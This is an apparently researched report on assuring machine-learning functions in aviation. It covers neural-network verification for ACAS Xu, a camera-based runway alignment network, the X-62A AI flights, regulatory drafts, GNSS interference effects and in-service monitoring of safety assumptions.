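In conventional avionics software, a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check that code. The touchdown error on Mars Polar Lander was one missing line, and someone who knew about the sensor's false signals could have found it by reading the code. Nobody can find an error in a neural network by reading its weights. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is drafting a standard for machine learning in aviation. Its presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), notes that people design conventional software for other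 people to understand, while a machine produces the detailed design of a learned function, and that nobody can trace this design directly to the function's purpose.

Code coverage also loses its meaning for a learned decision. If a hand-written program cuts a lander's engines only when the altitude is below 40 meters and a sensor indicates touchdown, the tests at level A must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. If no test reaches a line of code, either a test is missing or the line implements no requirement.

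The code that runs a neural network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions, so testing it on a single image can run nearly all of it. Code coverage is then almost complete, but engineers learn very little from it because the weights determine the network's behavior. They could instead record which units output zero and which pass on a total, but even 32 such units have more than four billion possible combinations.

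Engineers can test only a tiny fraction of the inputs a neural network might receive, and they have no readable design from which to work out what it does between the tests. People often describe the problem as unpredictability instead, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the committee's European half, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. But the committee's draft covers only functions that stop learning before they enter service. With fixed weights and ordinary care in the programming, a network of this kind gives the same output every time it receives the same input. It also performs the same number of multiplications each time, which makes its worst-case execution time easier to establish than that of many conventional programs.

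### ACAS Xu: a network with a table to copy

This difficulty is smallest when the right answers already exist in another form. An early version of the turn tables for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for an avionics computer. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the tables, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft are too close vertically (nine values). Each network takes the tables' other five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. It scores five options (no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system advises the one with the lowest score.

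With six layers of 50 units, each network has 13,305 adjustable numbers. The 45 networks together have about 600,000, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each. That is roughly a thousandth of the space the tables need.

The networks only approximate the tables, and a small error can change the advice. If the table gives a weak left turn a score of 11.0 and no alert 11.4, it advises the turn because the lower score wins. A network that scores them 11.3 and 11.2 is off by at most 0.3 but gives no alert. Average error is therefore a poor measure of these networks. Engineers can compare the advice at every point in the table, but this does not show what the network advises between those points.

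Reluplex, a program that researchers at Stanford University and their colleagues presented in 2017, can prove statements about whole ranges of inputs. Once it is settled which units give zero, the rest of the network is a set of linear equations, and a computer can determine whether any input in the range leads to a forbidden output. With 300 units there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, so Reluplex considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to. The team tested ten properties, including these four:

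| Property | Inputs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left | One network; 250 to 400 feet away, nearly opposite heading | Proved |
| Never silent if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 networks; 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, both aircraft very fast | Proved |
| No strong turn if the aircraft are far apart vertically | One network; every distance, direction and heading | Reluplex ran out of time |
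| After a weak left advisory, either the same advice or none if the aircraft are far apart vertically | One network; intruder behind, on nearly the same heading | Reluplex found a counterexample |

The first proof covers relative headings within a range of only about 0.3 degrees. At the speeds it allows, the aircraft are between a third of a second and four seconds apart, and they are already within 500 feet of each other, the horizontal threshold for a near midair collision. The proof shows that the network gives the expected answer, but not that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Reluplex could not settle the property that covered the widest range of inputs.

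Ten properties are also far from a complete specification. Each proof assumes that the inputs are correct and covers a single moment, while a real encounter is a series of advisories and responses. The proofs do not show that the original table is safe. Rounding in the proof program or the aircraft's computer can also make the real result differ from the mathematical one.

Engineers can deal with some of these gaps because the table is still available. They could use the network only in regions where they have proved its advice acceptable and keep the table for the rest, though the table would take up some memory.

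### Runway alignment: no table to copy

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) examines a hypothetical system that steers an airplane along the center of the runway after touchdown. A network estimates from camera pictures how far the airplane is from the center line and at what angle it is pointing. No table lists the right answer for every picture the camera might take. The flight management system uses the estimates to calculate corrections, and the autopilot steers. Paul, Prince and their colleagues, most of whom work at GE Aerospace, wrote the report for the FAA, but it is not FAA policy.

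The network already existed, and its makers had used a flight simulator to take pictures from the right wing of a Cessna on one runway, in the morning, in the afternoon, under overcast skies and at night. They reduced each picture to 128 brightness values so that Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, could analyze the network, but this discarded most of the detail in the pictures.

Because a trained network has no readable design, requirements on its data must partly replace requirements on its code. Paul and colleagues require the training data to include every known, non-malicious variation that can affect the output in the foreseeable operating conditions, which are stated in an *operational design domain*. For this network, an accurate domain would cover only one simulated runway, one type of airplane, one camera position and four kinds of light. The proposed system also has cameras on the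 nose and left wing, which would need their own pictures.

Engineers then measure *generalization*, which is how well the network performs on examples it did not see in training. Paul and colleagues report the following errors for networks trained under different conditions. Each value is a mean squared error combining position and angle, and lower is better.

| Trained on | Tested in the morning | Tested in the afternoon | Tested under overcast | Tested at night |
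|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on morning pictures does well in the morning, but its error is about 45 times as large at night. Training on all four conditions helps a great deal, but the night error is still four to six times the daytime errors. The average over all the test pictures would be about 6.4, which is not close to the error for either day or night.

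The danger of an error of 15.7 is also hard to judge. If the outputs are in meters and degrees, the typical error is about four meters if all of it is in position, or about four degrees if all of it is in the angle. An airplane rolling at 30 meters per second and pointed four degrees off course would move two meters sideways every second. Because 15.7 is an average, it also doesn't show how large the worst errors are.

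The test set contains 26,396 pictures. If none had produced a dangerous error, and the pictures were independent, engineers could claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one picture in 8,800 would produce one. At one picture a second, a 30-second landing roll uses 30 pictures, so that rate could still mean a dangerous error in about one landing in 300. The evidence would be weaker in practice, because pictures taken a second apart on the same runway are far from independent.

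*Robustness* checks examine what happens when an input changes slightly. If *x* is a picture, *x′* a slightly altered version and *f* the network's estimate, the requirement might be

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ whenever |x′ − x| ≤ ε,

where ε is the size of the change and δ the largest acceptable difference. Tools such as Marabou can sometimes prove this for every small change to a given picture. But a network whose estimate is consistently five meters wrong could pass, and so the check has to accompany a measurement of accuracy. It is also difficult to express a wet runway or a low sun as a small change in brightness values.

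*What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, an article by the trade publication Military Aerospace, explains that manufacturers must find the conditions in which a model becomes less reliable, including rare weather and incomplete sensor data. One way to keep a model within its limits in flight is an input filter that rejects pictures too unlike the training data. The filter does not catch every error, because a network can also be wrong about a picture that looks ordinary.

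### From hazards to an argument

Paul and colleagues trace the dangers from the airplane down to the network. For the airplane, they class both losing steering and steering wrongly as catastrophic. The camera units can fail to supply a correction or supply a misleading one. Inside the network, a small disturbance can produce a wrong estimate, or an unfamiliar image can cause the filter to reject the input.

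The filter therefore replaces the hazard of a wrong estimate with the hazard of no estimate. Many systems can safely give no answer, but an airplane rolling down a runway still needs steering. If low sun makes all three filters reject their pictures, the airplane loses steering.

The system uses three cameras, each with its own filter and network. A network cannot detect that its answer is wrong when the picture looks ordinary, so the researchers assign part of the protection to the flight management system, which must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. They offer this as a simple illustration, and it leaves several problems unsolved.

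The requirement measures time in cycles instead of seconds. Ten cycles take half a second at 20 cycles a second, but ten seconds at one cycle a second, the rate at which the network's makers collected the pictures. In ten seconds, an airplane rolling at 50 meters per second and pointing two degrees off would move 17 meters farther to one side. An announcement also does not steer the airplane, and in the version without a pilot, nobody is there to act on it.

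Two networks that agree on the same wrong answer would not trigger the announcement. Suppose each of the three networks is dangerously wrong once in 1,000 landings. If their errors were independent, at least two would be wrong together about three times in a million landings. If one error in ten came from a cause that affects all three, such as a kind of glare missing from the training data, that cause would produce 100 such cases in a million landings. Adding a fourth network with the same training would hardly help.

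Paul and colleagues bring the evidence together using the *Overarching Properties*, three properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative basis for approving software that does not fit existing standards.

*Intent* means the defined behavior is what the people who need the system want. For the network, this includes showing that the training data fit the operating conditions. *Correctness* means the implementation behaves as defined in those conditions. Engineers test the finished network, and then the version installed on the aircraft's computer, on data the developers have not used or seen. The pictures must also be processed exactly as in training, because a new way of calculating brightness could invalidate the tests even if the network's weights stay the same.

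*Innocuity* means that any part of the implementation not required by the defined behavior has no unacceptable effect. Engineers can look for such parts in conventional code and remove them, but a network has no parts that they can match with requirements. The researchers instead ask engineers to identify every way the network could contribute to a hazard, and to counter each with a requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output.

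This is a sensible way to connect the network with the safety of the airplane, but it relies on a complete list of failures, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove. They provide the structure of the argument but not the evidence for each step. They also leave open how to define an unfamiliar picture, how to test whether a data set is representative and how to assign a probability to a network's failure. These are some of the most important parts of the case for a system whose failure would be catastrophic.

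### When AI flew the X-62A

Engineers can flight-test a learned function long before the function meets civil standards, provided that something else protects the crew. The X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 that later flew the Guardrails safety-filter tests, first flew under AI control in December 2022. The flights were part of a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The software that controlled the aircraft was trained partly by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

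In September 2023, the AI flew the X-62A in mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the two aircraft had come within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI, but DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights. The team began with defensive maneuvers before moving on to offensive ones and nose-to-nose passes.

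Because these were real flights at high speed, they are much stronger evidence than a simulation that such software can control a fighter, but they are weak evidence about how often it fails. DARPA reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, so the flights did not all test the same system. Even 21 successful flights with unchanged software would only support a claim that it fails on less than about 13 percent of flights.

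The safety pilots were also a less effective safeguard when the aircraft were close together. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would have covered 2,000 feet in a little over a second. A pilot could not recognize and correct a wrong turn in that time, so safety at the closest point depended mainly on the planned separation and the gradual build-up of the tests.

### Rules, proposals and guidance

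European regulators have gone furthest toward specific rules for AI in civil aviation. EASA (2026) distinguishes systems that assist people (Level 1), systems that decide or act automatically under human oversight (Level 2), and *advanced automation*, which runs with little or no human intervention at the time (Level 3).

In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) gives the comment period as three months, and Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026) gave February as the expected end. AVweb reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific areas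 of aviation.

The November proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. A function that acts in the last two seconds fits poorly into that group even with a pilot aboard, because the pilot cannot oversee the action while it happens. EASA's latest concept paper, which was open for comment from June until August 12, 2026, comes closer to covering such a function. It extends EASA's guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning and *symbolic AI*, which reasons with explicit rules and facts (EASA, 2026).

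In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US FAA separates systems that have finished learning before use from those that continue to learn in service, and it favors starting with lower-risk uses. According to Paul and colleagues, the FAA also calls for using existing standards where suitable.

SAE International and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. The 2025 draft covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and the learning must be completed before use. Software that learned to fly by reinforcement learning would therefore not be covered. The draft also excludes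 anything above level C, so it would not cover the runway system, which Paul and colleagues place at level A.

| Document | Status in early October 2026 | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in | Yes, but it reaches aircraft mainly through aviation rules |
| EASA special conditions | Written for individual certification projects | Yes, for the project concerned |
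| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Comment period over; responses awaited | No, it is a proposal |
| EASA concept papers | Issue 2 published in 2024; Issue 3 proposed in June 2026 | No, they are guidance |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | No, it is a plan |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | No; after publication, authorities would still have to accept it as a way to comply |

Guidance can still affect what a manufacturer has to do. EASA says in its AI roadmap that it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the ordinary rules do not cover. Existing safety rules also still apply, so a learned function whose failure would be catastrophic must meet the usual safety target even though the standard for developing it is unfinished.

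### Advice, bounds or direct authority?

Many engineers would let a learned function advise a person or act only within limits that simpler software enforces. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue for such limits around large AI models in vehicles and drones. A model's good test scores do not show that the whole vehicle is safe, because information can be lost or misread between the sensors and the controls. They want the learned part to report when it is uncertain, and they rely on run-time assurance to keep the vehicle safe when that part is wrong.

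An altitude floor works well as a limit because a satellite receiver and an altimeter can measure height without using the network's output. The runway system is harder to check independently because satellite navigation for a Category I approach can be off horizontally by up to 40 meters without raising an alert, while the edge of a typical large runway is about 22 meters from its center line. A radio beam along the center line would be a better check, but a camera system is most useful at runways that don't have one. A second camera network could check the first, but it might fail in the same glare.

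Restricting the learned function to advice is a safeguard only if the person has both the time and the information to reject the advice. Pilots following a TCAS advisory cannot reliably judge whether it is necessary, and a learned system with the same deadline would in practice decide for them. EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

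The case for direct authority is therefore strongest where a learned function performs much better than any conventional one and neither a person nor a simple monitor can check it in time. EASA notes that some AI applications may bring safety improvements that conventional methods cannot. Refusing them authority could then lead to deaths, as refusing Auto GCAS authority over the pilot would have. But Auto GCAS follows rules that engineers can inspect, and they could estimate its failures in well-defined dives. A vision network would need comparable evidence about its rare failures, and engineers do not yet know how to supply all of it, as Paul and colleagues' open questions show.

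Direct authority is easier to defend for a network like those for ACAS Xu, which has few inputs, a table of reference answers and some properties that engineers can prove. For functions that interpret images, the evidence so far favors limiting their authority. The draft standard also leads to limits because it stops at level C, so a manufacturer who uses it must design the aircraft so that a failure of the learned function is no worse than major. In practice, this means adding a monitor and a backup that meet the higher level, or using the function only where there is time to recover from a wrong answer.

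## How is assurance kept valid once the system is in service?

If authorities approve a function only for places where there is time to recover from its mistakes, the approval depends on the aircraft staying in those places. Every approval depends on similar assumptions about traffic, terrain data, sensors, weather, maintenance and how people use the aircraft. Any of these assumptions can become false years after testing ends.

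*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) calls for a two-part *safety case*, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe for a given use in given surroundings. One part covers operation inside the defined context, and the other covers what happens if the system leaves it. The developer must also show that the system can recognize the boundary of that context. The guidance covers only work done before the system enters service, so operators need other methods to keep the safety case valid afterward.

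A function that must act within seconds has no time to detect a false assumption during the emergency. If a false satellite position drifts away from the true one at 5 meters per second, and a comparison with the inertial sensors can detect only differences above 50 meters, the comparison needs ten seconds to detect the error. That is too long for an airplane that must begin a pull-up within two seconds, but a comparison running since take-off would usually have detected the error much earlier.

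### Turning assumptions into limits

For each assumption, the manufacturer and operator can choose an observable sign that it has become false, set a limit for that sign, and decide in advance what to do if the limit is exceeded. The table gives examples, with invented limits, for a system that automatically steers a small airplane away from terrain.

| Assumption | Observable sign and limit | When to check | Action beyond the limit |
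|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite position is correct | Disagreement with the inertial sensors grows by more than 50 meters in a minute | Throughout the flight | Warn the pilot, climb clear of terrain and switch off the automatic recovery |
| The terrain map is current and covers the route | An old version, or a gap along the route | Before take-off | Update the map, or fly higher without the function |
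| The airplane can climb as the software expects | Weight above the approved limit, or any ice on the wings | Before take-off and in flight | Remove cargo, or leave the icing conditions |
| Mechanics find hidden faults in time | More than 100 flight hours since the last test | Before take-off | Test the system first |
| Other aircraft are rarely in the path of a recovery | Traffic close to that path on more than one flight in 1,000 | Monthly, from recordings | Avoid the busiest routes |
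| Pilots rarely fly close to terrain on purpose | More than one needless recovery in 1,000 flight hours | Monthly, from recordings | Adjust the trigger, or restrict the function near certain airfields |

The action must also be safe. Switching off the recovery high above flat land adds little risk, but in a cloudy mountain valley it removes the protection where the pilot needs it most. The limit must therefore leave time to climb before the recovery is switched off.

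When a flight crosses a limit, the engineers also have to find out whether the assumption failed only on that flight or is wrong in general. If it is wrong in general, they must change the design, the approved conditions or the safety case.

### Jamming, spoofing and false terrain warnings

Because of interference, the common assumption that satellite navigation is available and accurate is no longer reliable. *Jamming* drowns out the satellites' weak signals. *Spoofing* replaces them with counterfeit ones, so the receiver calculates a false position or time. Most of this interference comes from military activity around conflict zones and is not aimed at airliners.

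According to IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), aircraft lost the GPS signal a provisional 57.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 56.1 in 2024 and 28.1 in 2021. Aircraft recorded the data automatically, so these rates do not depend on pilots' willingness to report. But the rates cover only lost signals, so they may miss spoofing, which can leave a receiver appearing to work normally. Benoit Figuet, a researcher who tracks interference, estimates that it affects about 900 flights a day, according to Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (2026).

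A terrain warning system checks for terrain ahead by placing the airplane's position on a digital map. If spoofing moves that position into a mountain range, the system may warn the crew to pull up even when the airplane is over the sea. In April 2024, an airplane approaching an airport in clear weather received such a warning and climbed to 6,500 feet without clearance, although the published altitude for a missed approach was 2,000 feet. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide by the association of air traffic service providers, gives the climb rate as 4,700 feet per minute. At that rate, an airplane climbs through the usual 1,000 feet of vertical separation between flights in 13 seconds.

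Two months later, a crew cruising at 37,000 feet climbed 400 feet in response to a terrain warning while another airplane was approaching from the opposite direction at 38,000 feet. That left 600 feet of vertical separation instead of the required 1,000. Mount Everest is about 29,000 feet high, so checking the warning against the pressure altimeter would have shown that it was false.

False terrain warnings can also block true traffic warnings, because the aircraft's alerting system gives "pull up" priority over TCAS. A crew climbing in response to a false terrain warning may therefore get no warning about an airplane above it. Controllers can still warn the crew if their radar works, but some radars also rely on satellites for timing. In August 2024, interference affected three of the five radars at one control center, and for about five seconds every aircraft on one sector's screen jumped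 back to an earlier position.

The effects of GPS interference can last after the airplane leaves the affected area. IATA examined about 370,000 flights and found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner flying at 240 meters per second travels over 430 kilometers in that time, so it may reach an airport with no interference before its receiver recovers. A 2024 workgroup on spoofing, whose findings are on ICAO's website, reported that terrain warning systems do not work correctly after spoofing, even when GPS returns. IATA lists both missing and false warnings among the possible effects.

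Pilots get used to false terrain warnings. One pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes have to silence them with a switch, and the president of the international pilots' federation said that such events were becoming normal. Silencing a false alarm is reasonable at cruising height, but a crew that forgets to restore the warning before descending, or that has learned to ignore it, has lost its protection against flying into terrain.

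A rough estimate suggests that such interference alone could use up the whole allowance for false recoveries in a system that flies the escape itself. In one region near a conflict zone, CANSO counted 2,653 interference reports in 2024, of which 32, or 1.2 percent, involved a terrain warning. If the same share of the GPS losses that IATA counted triggered an automatic recovery, there would be about seven false recoveries in 10,000 flights, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour if each flight lasted three hours. LeClair and colleagues would allow 10⁻⁵ in cruise for false recoveries that create a risk of collision, and 10⁻⁴ for harmless ones. The estimate mixes two kinds of data and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

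EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin revised in July, recommends checks before, during and after flight. Airlines should not send an airplane into a known affected area if a backup to satellite navigation is broken, except for one flight to a repair station. Any substitute for a broken system must also work without satellites. In flight, crews should compare their position with ground-based radio beacons and the satellite time with another clock. Afterward, they should report what happened, and airlines should search their flight recordings for interference. EASA (2026) updates a list of affected regions weekly, which helps airlines plan.

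These recommendations are not mandatory because EASA does not currently consider the problem an "unsafe condition", though it says this could change. Leaving them voluntary is defensible for a warning system with an alert crew, since withdrawing the system would remove protection against real terrain from every flight. It would be much harder to defend for an automatic recovery system, because the airplane could begin to climb before the crew had cross-checked anything.

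Authorities also need to know where the interference is. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the FAA does not continuously monitor jamming threats to aviation communications (Ryan, 2026, *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*).

### NASA's tests of a drone that checks its own risk

A drone can make some of these checks itself. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, describes tests of such a system on an eight-rotor drone. An ordinary commercial autopilot flew the planned route, while separate NASA computers monitored for hazards and could change the autopilot's mode. The system used preset limits and priorities.

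| Sign of danger | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation | 6 satellites, or a horizontal uncertainty of 10 meters | Land immediately |
| Weak battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Lost pilot radio link | Control pulse below a minimum length | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Obstacle nearby | Less than 50 feet away | Hover |
| Possible loss of control | Combination of likelihood and expected harm | Continue, fly to the landing point or land immediately |

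To judge the expected harm, the software calculated once a second where the drone would fall. It combined the drone's impact energy with the number of people there and whether buildings would shelter them. If several hazards occurred together, the software prioritized landing immediately, then flying to the landing point, then hovering. It also checked that the autopilot could carry out the command. For example, it would not allow a flight to the landing point unless navigation was working properly.

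In the first 61 flights, from August 2021 to July 2022, the computers only recorded what they would have done. In the next 54, up to October 2023, they could control the autopilot's mode. On one of these flights, the drone hovered twice near buildings, headed for its landing point when it approached a crowd, and later began an immediate landing. In the last two cases, the software also recommended a hover, and it correctly chose the higher-priority response. Ancel and colleagues report no significant delays or errors in the software.

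The buildings and crowds existed only in the software. The researchers entered a constant high wind into the risk calculation and did not damage the motors, so the tests did not include a real loss of control. After each response, the pilot took over and flew past the hazard. The flights therefore showed that the system selected and sent the intended commands, but not that those commands would have protected people in a city. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that validation was incomplete.

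The limits also rest on assumptions. If the drone responds within a second and slows by 2 meters per second each second, it needs about 11 meters to stop from 5 meters per second, which fits within the 50-foot (15-meter) limit. From 10 meters per second, it needs 35 meters and hits the building. Counting satellites can reveal jamming but not spoofing, because a spoofer can supply plenty of convincing signals. To detect spoofing, the drone would need to check its satellite position against one from a source that does not use satellites.

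### Updating software and maps

An update can make a safety argument false even when the new software works as intended. Suppose an update smooths a jet's altitude readings but delays them by 0.2 seconds. The smoothing passes every test, but because of the delay, a jet diving at 150 meters per second now needs 480 meters to recover instead of 450. If automatic recovery is still set to trigger at 450 meters, the jet hits the ground at about 42 meters per second.

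Engineers therefore need to trace a change to everything that uses the changed output, including the timing calculations, the monitor and the backup. They should repeat the tests of the complete function at its most demanding limits, along with any test for a fault that an earlier version fixed. They also need to check that each old protection still works. Amazon's two drones shut off their propellers in the air after a software update gave them a false altitude. A test in which the altitude reading suddenly fell to zero during flight could have revealed the danger.

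Maps need the same control. A checksum, a number calculated from the data, can reveal that a file changed during loading, but not that the original map was missing a hill. Engineers can compare each new map with the previous one and investigate large differences. A new radio mast may be real, but a valley that has become 300 meters shallower is probably an error. Engineers can then replay old flights and known accidents with the new map. Each aircraft should also record its map and software versions so that, when an error is found, the operator can find every other aircraft that has it.

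A new version can first run without authority, as NASA's system did in its first 61 flights, while the old version keeps control. Engineers examine every disagreement between the two. If 20 aircraft each make five flights a day, they complete 3,000 flights in a month, which gives a 95 percent chance of seeing a problem that occurs once in 1,000 flights. Real emergencies are too rare to appear in such a trial, so the operator still needs to simulate them.

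If an update proves dangerous, reverting to the previous version may be the quickest remedy, as with the A320 computers in 2025. Engineers must still check that the old version works with the current maps and equipment. If no version is safe, the operator must restrict or withdraw the function.

Whether to withdraw a system depends on what protection remains without it. In the invented Auto GCAS example, the airplanes would be safer without the system if a new fault made it cause more than seven collisions per million flight hours. An operator that accepted at most one such collision per million hours would withdraw it much sooner. Withdrawal may be necessary only in the affected region, but if the system does something dangerous that engineers can't explain, that is a reason to stop using every copy that the same cause could affect until they understand what happened.

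### Learning before there is a crash

An operator cannot wait for collisions to measure such rates. In the region that CANSO studied, the interference reports for 2024 included nine climbs without clearance and one loss of the required separation, all of which a study of collisions alone would have missed.

Needless interventions are also frequent enough to reveal a change quickly. Suppose a manufacturer predicts one per 1,000 flight hours and the fleet flies 10,000 hours a month, so about ten a month would be normal. Twenty or more would occur by chance in less than 1 percent of months, so the operator should then look for a new cause, such as a faulty map or a new flying school near a ridge.

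This works only if the reports are reasonably complete and the operator knows how many hours the fleet flew. CANSO notes that the rules for reporting interference are unclear and that crews do not report every event, sometimes deciding whether to report based on how severe the effects were. A rise in reports may therefore reflect greater awareness instead of greater danger. Safety offices in regions near conflict zones can also receive thousands of reports, more than they can easily process. Automatic recordings avoid much of this problem, and IATA recommends them as the more consistent source, with pilots' reports as a supplement.

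A useful record includes the sensor readings, the software and map versions, the command, the crew's response and the remaining distance to the danger. The crew can explain why an intervention was unnecessary, which the recordings may not show.

Near misses may have different causes from crashes, so reducing their number does not necessarily prevent crashes. This is a good reason to investigate how each near miss could have become worse, not just count them. But frequent near misses can also be a direct warning. Airplanes and helicopters often came close to each other around Reagan National Airport in the years before the 2025 collision, but the FAA removed the dangerous section of the helicopter route only afterward. If a limit on near misses had been agreed in advance, someone would have had to review the route earlier.

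Failures to act are harder to find because they produce no warning and the crew may not notice them. Operators can replay recorded flights against an independent terrain map to look for moments when the system should have acted but did not.
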